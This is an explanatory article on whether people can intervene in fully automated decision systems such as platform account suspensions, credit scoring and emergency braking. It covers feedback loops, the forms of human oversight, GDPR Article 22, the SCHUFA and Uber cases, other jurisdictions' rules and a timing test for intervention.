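# Human intervention in fully automated closed-loop decision systems: cost, technical feasibility and fallback remedies

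## What a closed-loop decision system is and where a person could step in

A closed-loop decision system is a computer system that makes a decision, carries it out and uses the outcome as input to later decisions, with no person in between. Such systems suspend accounts on some online platforms, refuse credit at some lenders, and adjust doses in some insulin pumps while the patient sleeps. The term comes from control engineering, where a loop is closed when a device's output returns to it as an input. A thermostat, for example, heats a room and then measures the room's temperature. Human intervention means that a person with authority and information examines a decision and can change or stop it. Many laws and ethics codes promise this to people affected by automated decisions. Operators often reply that it is too expensive, or that the system has acted before anyone could look.

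The number of such systems depends on how strictly one defines them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, as did 10 percent of large ones. In finance, firms classed 55 percent of their AI applications as automated decision-making, but only 2 percent of these ran fully autonomously. The ICO adds that many organisations describe their systems as decision support because a person remains somewhere in the process, though that description doesn't show how much the person does.

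### One cycle, step by step

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decisions in terms of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how connected processes change over time. Its scheme applies to an online marketplace that suspends sellers for suspected fraud.

1. **Data.** The platform collects features of an account, written *x*: its age, its payment history, complaints from buyers.
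2. **Score.** A trained model *f* turns the features into an estimate, *ŷ* = *f*(*x*), of how likely the account is to be fraudulent.
3. **Threshold.** Software compares the score with a cut-off *ȳ*. If *ŷ* ≥ *ȳ*, the decision is to suspend. Nothing else enters into it.
4. **Action.** The platform closes the seller's listings and freezes the balance.
5. **Outcome.** Later the truth about an account, *y*, may come to light. Buyers report that goods never arrived, or months pass without trouble.
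6. **Next input.** The platform adds the pair (*x*, *y*) to its data and retrains the model, and the new *f* scores the next seller.

The loop is closed, in Pagan and colleagues' sense, because the decision in step 3 determines what anyone can observe in step 5. Retraining alone would not close it. If the same outcomes came in whatever the platform decided, they would call it an open-loop system with memory.

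### Why errors can stay hidden

A suspended seller can neither defraud anyone nor show, by trading honestly, that the suspension was a mistake, so step 5 stays empty for that account. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records never show whether the defendant would have missed it if released. The same gap occurs wherever a decision screens people in or out. It hides wrongful suspensions more than missed fraud, because a fraudster whom the system overlooks will usually surface in complaints, while an honest seller whom it suspends produces no record of honest trading.

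The operator still has to decide how to handle suspended accounts in step 6. It can leave them out, so the model learns only from sellers whom earlier versions let through, much as a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. Or it can record each suspension as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a study of fraudulent bank account applications, describes the second approach as common practice.

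In an invented example, a platform has 100,000 seller accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly suspends 5 percent of the 99,000 honest accounts, or 4,950. Of the 5,750 suspended accounts, 800, or 14 percent, are fraudulent. But if the platform records every suspension as fraud, it will count 5,750 correct suspensions, no wrongful ones and 200 misses. Fraud will also appear to affect nearly 6 percent of accounts instead of 1 percent. The next model then trains on 4,950 honest sellers labeled as fraudsters, and will tend to flag others who resemble them.

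Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in applications to a large retail bank. As mislabelled cases built up, the true rate of wrongful flags rose well above the rate the operator would have seen in its own data, and the disparity between older and younger applicants tended to widen.

Retraining is only one way a decision can affect later ones. A past suspension may sit in the seller's file and raise the next score. Sellers who expect unfair treatment may leave, so the data contain fewer people like them. Pagan and colleagues give the example of non-native speakers who give up on voice assistants that misunderstand them. A lender that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm the score. But Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it, and platforms need feedback to keep up with fraudsters,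 who change their methods to get past a model.

A reviewer who asks a suspended seller for invoices can uncover hidden errors, because the invoices are evidence that the loop could not have produced. That evidence can get the seller reinstated, and it can also correct the data if the operator feeds the result back into step 6. However, sellers who give up without appealing are not counted, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the system makes few mistakes.

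### Three places for a person

People who write about this usually say that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they don't use these phrases consistently. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces them to engineering diagrams in which a human joins a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator, and contrasts that with the everyday sense in which a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" just by passing on news. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, use "out of the loop" for a human who reviews a decision after it has taken effect, while Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use it for a system that runs without direct human intervention. The terms "prior approval", "live supervision" and "review on request" are clearer.

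**Prior approval** puts a person between steps 3 and 4, and no suspension takes effect until that person agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate. It is the only arrangement of the three that can stop every wrongful suspension before the seller loses a sale. It does not catch frauds that scored below the cut-off, since nobody sends those to the reviewer, and a real fraudster can keep trading while the case waits in a queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this form of control as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when cases come too fast. Similarly, Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case is a necessary part of the process, but does not oversee it unless they use some judgment. Strictly speaking, a system with a real approval step is no longer a closed-loop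 decision system. This partly explains the resistance to prior approval, because the ICO lists speed and scale among the reasons organisations automate.

**Live supervision** leaves the loop closed. The system acts by default, while a person watches and can interrupt it. Baum and Laux call this a switch. It works best against a run of errors. If suspensions jump tenfold after a software update, a supervisor can halt the system before it reaches the next thousand sellers. It is weak against a single wrongful suspension, which looks like all the others on a dashboard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that supervisors need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. A system that records its own mistakes as successes will not provide that signal.

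The supervisor's powers also matter. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish a monitor who can only let a process run or stop it from a person whose answers shape the result, and they list insufficient reaction time among the ways such arrangements fail. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, nonetheless treats oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it describes the moment before an output takes effect as the critical window, useful only to an operator with the time, information and authority to act.

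**Review on request** comes after step 4, when the seller contests the suspension and a person re-examines it. Lazcoz and de Hert give the example of a refused credit card application, where a human must be able to reconsider the machine's decision. A review can reopen the seller's account and release the balance, but it cannot recover the weeks of lost trade. It also does not help sellers who never ask for one. Some may not ask because, as the EDPS observes, people do not always know that a machine made a decision about them. The same error can also affect other sellers unless someone corrects the data or the model.

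Baum and Laux draw the line between stopping a harm and repairing it at the moment the output takes effect, however long the person takes. A bank that holds a day's refusals until someone has checked the batch can still stop every wrong one, even hours after the software produced it. Operators can often choose when a decision takes effect, so they have some control over how much time a reviewer gets.

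### Decisions about people and control actions

Credit refusals, account suspensions and benefit cuts are decisions about a person. The law of automated decisions mostly concerns these. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and the UK's ICO defines automated decision-making in the same terms. A solely automated decision, in this sense, is one about a person that no human meaningfully took part in. A control action adjusts a physical or financial process and doesn't rule on anyone's application or conduct, though a person's life may depend on it. Examples include a program selling shares, a car braking and a pump delivering insulin.

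Speed is a bigger problem for control actions. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous car that asks the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct it. The same car has a gate, a switch and a function too fast for either, which is a good reason to ask about intervention for each function separately. People can still set the braking distance beforehand. Review on request does little for emergency braking. An investigator can find out why the car braked, which may help the next driver, but the braking cannot be reversed.

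Feedback also differs. If an insulin pump gives too much insulin, a working sensor will soon detect the falling blood sugar, though possibly too late. A wrongful suspension may never be discovered, even though there was usually time to check it. Some decisions leave little time for a check and can also produce errors that go unnoticed. For example, when a bank's software declines a card payment at a shop counter, it makes a decision about a person at nearly the speed of a control action.

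People also disagree about whether a machine that applies a fixed rule is making a decision. Kalev and Vranjanin, in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, imagine a website that accepts only cards issued in the United States. They argue that a person made that choice in advance and the software merely executes it, so the law on automated decisions should not apply. Both work as privacy managers for companies, one of them at the payments firm Paysafe, and the argument suits such firms. It is plausible for a flowchart that anyone can trace, but not for the marketplace. People there may have chosen the cut-off, but the score comes from a model that keeps changing in response to past outcomes, and no one decided in advance that a seller with this particular history should be removed.

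### The operators' objection

When operators say that human intervention is not feasible, they may mean that it costs too much or that it cannot happen in time.

Two American trade associations complained about the burden of human review in comments on Colorado's rules for automated decisions. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, says a review function requires qualified reviewers, training, access to the primary evidence, and systems for tracking and documentation, and that firms might get two months or less to build all this (AFSA, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association objects to the volume of requests (CCIA, 2026). It argues that if the right to human review covered routine matters such as shift assignments, with a 30-day clock on each request, the load would overwhelm any realistic compliance effort. Both groups have an interest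 in lighter rules. The two months AFSA mentions are for setting up a department, not examining a case, and CCIA contrasts routine matters with hiring rejections and dismissals, which it treats as high-impact decisions. Neither complaint shows that a person could not review a contested decision within 30 days.

The objection that there is no time for human review is different. A car's emergency stop happens too fast for anyone to review it first, and no budget can remove that physical limit. When an operator raises the same objection about suspending a seller's account, the obstacle is more often cost, since the platform could usually hold the seller's payouts for a day while someone reviewed the case.

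Where review fails on either ground, there are four possible substitutes. Operators can build in limits and pauses, which keep the system within bounds people set beforehand or put it into a safe state, such as a halted trade or a default insulin rate. In an independent logic review, someone outside the team that runs the system examines its decision logic, meaning the rules, model, inputs and thresholds that turn data about a case into an outcome. This review covers the whole system instead of one seller's case. A machine recheck is a second automated examination of a contested decision. Under no-fault compensation, operators pay for a defined harm without making the victim prove negligence.

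## What the law requires and whether cost is an excuse

An operator who finds human review too expensive or too slow may still have a legal duty to provide it, and usually does under the EU's GDPR. Article 22 has exceptions, but expense isn't one of them, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software suspend drivers with no person involved. Brazil's president, by contrast, struck a duty of human review out of the data protection law in 2019, citing the burden on business models and on credit. The UK, California and Finland have their own rules, and the EU is considering an amendment to Article 22.

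### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability or performance at work. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human involvement. A seller who makes a living on a marketplace would very likely meet the threshold if the platform suspended their account, while someone selling one old bicycle probably would not. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a suspended limited company cannot rely on Article 22.

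Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their joint 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority took the same position in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case warrants.

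**The exceptions.** Paragraph 2 permits a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how it processes the data;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable measures to protect the person;
- the person has given explicit consent.

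Feasibility can affect whether automation counts as "necessary". The 2018 guidelines interpret the word strictly, so automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. But they also accept that the quantity of data sometimes makes routine human involvement impractical or impossible. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to produce a shortlist. An operator who could hire enough reviewers but would rather not has a weaker argument than this employer, who can argue that people could not practically sift the applications.

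Under paragraph 3, a controller who relies on contract or consent must provide at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A large volume of cases can therefore justify automating the first decision, but the controller must still provide human review on request. The employer with tens of thousands of applicants may let software draw up the shortlist, but must have a person review any rejection that an applicant contests.

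Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law must provide the safeguards instead, and Article 22 does not list them. The preamble includes human intervention among the suitable safeguards, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is, so legislatures have more freedom than companies to design a substitute for human intervention. Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and both cases require safeguards.

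The GDPR mentions expense where it is meant to count. Article 25, on designing systems to protect data, tells controllers to take account of "the cost of implementation". Article 14 excuses a controller from informing people whose data came from elsewhere if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Article 22 contains neither phrase. Under Article 12, a controller must normally act on Article 22 requests free of charge, but may charge a fee or refuse if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because it is repetitive. Ten thousand sellers who each contest one suspension have not made repetitive requests, so the number of requests, which American trade associations complain about, would be a poor defence in Europe. The natural reading is that a company that cannot afford to review contested decisions may not automate them on the basis of contract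 or consent.

### Scores that someone else relies on

Many operators buy their scores from another company, and for years it was unclear which of the two made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and to erase allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

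The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that SCHUFA's view would leave an applicant with nobody who both owed a review and had the information to carry one out. SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it had not refused anyone, and the bank, which had, could not explain how the score was produced.

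Under the ruling, the fraud score in the previous section's marketplace example could itself count as the decision, even before any software compares it with a threshold. If the platform bought its scores from a vendor and suspended nearly everyone above the cut-off, the vendor might owe sellers human intervention too. That would still be true if an employee at the platform confirmed whatever the score implied. The ruling doesn't establish how much reliance on a score is too much. The answer was easy in that case because the German court that referred it had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a lender who departs from the score in a third of cases.

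The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Because the Article is worded as a "right", some companies had argued that they could automate until somebody objected. After SCHUFA, an operator who meets none of the exceptions breaks the law even if nobody complains or asks for a review.

Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other uses of credit data. According to PPC Land, Austria's regulator ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators violated the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

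### The Uber fine

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, the Uber case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and 290 million euros in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. The decision on automated suspensions is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later.

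The case concerned two systems that Uber ran between 2018 and 2022. One looked for fraud. Sterling explains in the Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The other used customer ratings. A low rating could lead to a temporary suspension, and the authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal.

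The authority held that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions, whether the system suspended a driver temporarily or removed one permanently. It considered the effect significant, even when the suspension was temporary, because a blocked driver cannot take rides and so earns nothing through the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists a second violation, of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds that Uber has stopped both practices.

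Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". She was calling for prior approval, which goes further than the review on request that paragraph 3 requires of a company with a valid exception. Because Uber has contracts with its drivers, contractual necessity is the obvious exception for it to claim. But the authority found a violation, so no exception made the arrangement lawful. Without an exception, a company can comply only by giving a person a real part in the decision before it takes effect.

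Uber disputes both the decision and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that only a small number of drivers were affected, and that 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated such accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. In a statement reported in the Associated Press article *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company said it had discontinued the policies years ago and pointed to its human reviews and drivers' opportunity to appeal. Uber has appealed against the fine, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

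The figure of 126 covers only deactivations for low ratings in one year. It leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the Dutch authority has not published a total. A small number may support a smaller fine, but it is hardly a defence, since Article 22 protects each driver individually. It also makes the absence of a reviewer harder to excuse, because if 126 is right, someone at Uber would have had to review one low-rating deactivation every three days across Europe. Reviewing the fraud suspensions may have been much more work, but in these replies Uber relied on the small scale of the problem and on the reviews it says it had, and did not argue that review was too expensive.

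The parties contradict each other about permanent removals, and the appeal may have to resolve that. Proof that an employee handled each case would help Uber only if the employee did more than confirm the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a separate case in which drivers had challenged their dismissal for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that the team's role was much more than symbolic.

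*Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one against Meta. It equals about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly 44.5 billion euros, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. The sum may still change, because companies often get large fines reduced or overturned. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge. The fine rests on a reading of Article 22 under which a threshold must not cut off someone's income with no person involved. That reading is likely to last longer than the sum, since it follows from the wording of paragraph 1 and from the SCHUFA ruling.

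### Brazil's veto

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD) originally went as far as the GDPR on human review. Its Article 20 let people request that a natural person review any decision based solely on automated processing that affected their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. A presidential decree in December 2018 removed the words "by a natural person". Congress restored the requirement in 2019 as a separate paragraph, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July and Congress let the veto stand.

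The official reasons were economic. According to the veto message, requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It would interfere with how financial institutions analyse credit risk, and so reduce the volume of credit and affect its price. It would also, according to the message, have consequences for inflation and monetary policy.

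The veto message gave no figures for any of this, and it treated the duty as if it applied to every decision, when a person would have reviewed only contested ones. The effect on credit would depend on how many borrowers asked for a review and how long each one took, and the cost would affect inflation only if it were large relative to all lending. Congress had also anticipated the problem of small companies. The vetoed paragraph left the details to the data protection authority, which was to take account of the organisation's nature and size and the volume of its processing. The authority could therefore have given start-ups a lighter duty, whereas the veto relieved the largest banks as well. The concern about credit is still reasonable for very small loans, where an hour of a reviewer's time might cost more than the lender earns.

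Since the veto, Brazilians have had a right to a review but not to a human reviewer, so a company can review a contested decision with a second automated check. The authority revisited the subject in a consultation on automated processing that drew 124 contributions in 2025.

Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, number 2338 of 2023, would restore human review for high-risk systems. As first introduced, it gave people affected by such a system a right to human intervention or review. If the operator could demonstrate that this was impossible, it had to provide effective alternatives, so that the contested decision was reanalysed with the person's arguments considered, and repair any damage. Showing only that review was expensive would not have qualified an operator for this exception. The Senate passed a revised bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version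 has a right to human review that takes into account the context, the risk and the state of technological development. This looser wording gives companies more to dispute. Unless Congress enacts the bill or otherwise amends Article 20, the rule left by the veto still applies.

### The UK, California, platform work and Finland

In February 2026 the **UK** replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which drop the general ban but keep the safeguards. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Whether involvement was meaningful depends partly on the extent of profiling. Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one for decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, a company no longer needs consent, contractual necessity or a specific law, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the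 data. Article 22C requires the company to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

A British operator can therefore treat staff costs as a legitimate reason to take people out of the original decision, but not as a reason to refuse a review. The change is likely to save money because reviewers see only the cases that people bring to them, and many people never ask for a review. A Dutch survey from April 2026, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

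**California's** rules on automated decision technology, issued by its privacy agency, apply from 1 January 2027 to systems that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must let people opt out and decide about them some other way, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably find the appeal cheaper, because an opt-out requires a second procedure for everyone who asks for it in advance, including people the software would have accepted.

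A further exception covers hiring, admissions, the allocation of work and pay. A business need not offer either the opt-out or the appeal for these decisions if it uses the system only for that purpose, and the system works as it should and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no right to reach a person. The business can rely on evidence about the system as a whole instead of reviewing the individual case.

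For workers in the position of Uber's drivers, by contrast, Article 10 of the **EU's platform work directive** requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This duty of prior approval applies whether or not the worker has consented or automation is necessary for the contract. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and give them the training and authority to override automated decisions. A worker can request a further review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

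Under the directive, paying for reviewers is part of the cost of running a labour platform, and there is no exemption for platforms that find the expense too heavy. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive protects people who perform platform work, such as drivers and couriers, and would not normally help an independent seller on a marketplace.

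**Finland** limits what public authorities may automate. Amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, allow an authority to decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software has to follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. A dissatisfied person must be able to demand a correction free of charge, and an official handles that demand. This is the kind of authorising law that Article 22 of the GDPR permits.

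Finland's approach keeps the cost down by restricting automation to cases where a reviewer would have little to weigh. A housing benefit determined by income, rent and household size may qualify. An official would have to judge whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline. A fraud model that keeps retraining, like the marketplace's, would have great difficulty meeting the requirement that people draw up the rules in advance.

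PPC Land reports that Kenya also requires human review on appeal. Kenya's regulator adopted a structure in 2026 that sends contested decisions to a person with the authority to reverse them.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which a controller may make them. More importantly, it would change the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception. At present, a regulator can challenge a company's claim of necessity by pointing to a workable human alternative. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the same decision would no longer prevent a company from relying on the exception.

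Critics object that this lets companies create the necessity themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy campaign organisations, writes in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. The objection has force, because a lender that closes its branches and dismisses its loan officers could say that its contracts now require automated decisions. On the other hand, the existing test is awkward for services that nobody would want to run by hand, such as approving small purchases on credit at an online checkout. A person could in theory decide each one, but few customers would wait.

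Member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have changed their position on Article 22 several times. Their first draft, in February 2026, removed the Commission's amendment, and *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, described this as keeping the existing ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the version proposed in the second draft was practically the same as the current law. It warned that regulators would go on interpreting the article as before and that the obstacles to automated decisions would remain.

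The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, restores the amendment and keeps the three exceptions. Its preamble states that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it, and that the controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. For decisions under contract or consent, the draft retains at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome.

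PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's proposal. That seems right about whether Uber could automate suspensions at all, since it could have relied more easily on its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to inform suspended drivers properly and offer them human intervention. The proposal would put EU companies in roughly the same position as British ones. They could leave people out of the first decision in more cases, but would have to involve a person when somebody contests it.

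None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have settled their own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February. In March, the heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, so this one will miss the deadline. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 remains in force, and a company that automates significant decisions assuming the amendment will pass runs the same legal risk that Uber did.

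## Testing whether a person can intervene in time

A company may owe people human intervention under Article 22 and still run a system that nobody could stop before it did damage. Four questions help an operator, or someone judging the operator, to find out whether a person could really step in:

1. Is the time before harm longer than the time a person needs to notice, understand and act?
2. Can the person see what the system saw?
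3. Can anyone undo the action afterwards?
4. Does stopping one decision break others that depend on it?

Whether a person can intervene in time can differ between prior approval, live supervision and review on request. A bank's software may complete a transfer in seconds, while the bank's staff may have a week to review a transfer that the software refused.

### The time inequality

Nuclear engineers worked out a version of the time question for fires. After a fire, plant staff may have to leave the control room and turn a valve by hand, and the regulator wants to know whether they would get there soon enough. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide from 2007, sets this out as a timeline that starts with the first sign of fire. The time staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, plus a margin,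 must not exceed the time available. In a closed-loop decision system there may be no alarm to start the clock, so the time to notice belongs in the sum as well:

*N* + *U* + *A* + *M* ≤ *H*

Here *N* is the time a person needs to notice the problem, *U* the time to understand it, *A* the time to act, *M* a safety margin and *H* the time until harm.

*H* depends on the kind of intervention. Under live supervision, *H* is the time between the wrong decision and the damage the supervisor is there to prevent. Under prior approval, it is how long the decision can wait before the delay itself does harm or a deadline passes. Under review on request, some harm has usually happened by the time someone requests the review, and *H* is how long the rest can still be reversed. A system can therefore fail the inequality for prior approval and easily pass it for review on request.

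Operators can easily underestimate *A*, which in the Commission's guide includes fetching tools and procedures, travelling to the right place and checking that the action worked. On an online platform, the equivalent might be finding a colleague with the right permissions and waiting for a change to reach every server. *N* includes any time a case spends in a queue, which depends on how many reviewers the operator pays for. For *H*, the guide recommends the shortest plausible value, since an overestimate would make an unworkable plan look safe.

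The margin accounts for the difference between a feasible action and a reliable one. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore wants plants to time a demonstration by a randomly chosen crew, with staff starting from wherever they usually work and no equipment laid out in advance. If the task takes 15 minutes in the demonstration and could take 30 without endangering the plant, the margin is 100 percent. The guide doesn't require a margin that large, but it is a reasonable starting point for an operator with no better figure.

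Even with ample time, a person may not respond correctly. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on industrial plant alarms from the safety engineering firm exida, gives an operator a 90 percent chance of responding correctly with more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and someone to watch the process during breaks. The figure is an assumption for safety calculations, not a measurement. It is probably too high for people who watch a fraud dashboard, because few of them work under such good conditions.

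If a test shows that a person can't intervene in time, that can be a reason for more automation instead of less. GlobalSpec describes a nuclear standard in which time requirements determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or a machine must.

### Seeing, undoing and stopping

Extra time does not help a person who cannot tell that anything is wrong. The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight are access to the relevant information, a means of intervening, the freedom to use it, and intentions that fit the role. It quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. A human monitor can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. This may be enough to catch an order for a million shares where a thousand would be normal, but it is unlikely to catch a credit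 score that is wrong by 40 points.

Ideally, the person also sees something that the system missed. The EDPS recalls a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver watching the road might have seen the truck, but operators cannot assume that drivers will be watching. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver was in a position to see the road and had the controls to stop the car, but *N* was too long.

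If people can easily reverse an action, they can review it later. But reversal is often only partial. For example, reinstating a suspended seller does not recover the sales lost during the suspension.

Stopping a system can also do harm. A bank that halts all outgoing payments to catch one fraudulent transfer will hold up wages and rent too. A trading firm that stops halfway through a series of trades may be left holding shares it had planned to resell within seconds. In cases like these, the person needs both an off switch and a safe state, prepared in advance, for the system to fall back to.

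### Five decisions compared

The table applies the test to five automated decisions. "Time available" is the time before the decision has to take effect or begins to do harm. The figures for braking and suspension depend on assumptions explained below.

| Decision | Time available | Prior approval | Live supervision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for an online advertisement | 80 to 1,000 milliseconds | No | Of a campaign, not of single bids | Yes, for disputed charges |
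| EU instant payment | 10 seconds | By the payer, not by bank staff | Of the service, not of single payments | Yes, if the bank refused the payment |
| Emergency braking | About half a second | No | No | Only to investigate |
| Insulin adjustment | Minutes | Impractical for every dose | Yes, if an alarm reaches the patient | Only to correct settings |
| Account suspension | Hours or days | Usually | Yes, for runs of errors | Yes |

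**Online advertising.** When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, software acting for advertisers bids for that space. According to Google's *Real-time Bidding*, Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bid, depending on the format and the type of auction, and excludes later bids. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* states that this limit includes the messages' travel time and that at most 2 percent of requests should exceed it. The limit is too short for a person to read the request, let alone judge it.

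People can intervene before the auction. Google's *Bid filtering* describes how Google removes advertisements it has already disapproved and rejects bids above 5,000 dollars per thousand views, or 5 dollars for a single view, to guard against bugs and misconfigured software. An advertiser's staff can also pause a campaign that is spending too much. Losing any one bid matters little because the auction can go ahead without it. The parties can correct a wrong charge weeks later, though they cannot undo a viewer's exposure to an advertisement.

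For instant payments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make the money available within ten seconds after the payer's bank receives the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Bank staff cannot examine a payment in ten seconds, because just opening the file could take that long.

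The payer can still check the payment before the time limit starts to run. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer, and warn of any mismatch. Customers can also set a maximum amount per transfer or per day. These safeguards matter because the payer may have no chance to recover the money before it reaches the other account. Staff can more easily correct a wrongful refusal, because the money has not left and the customer can try again once staff have cleared the payment.

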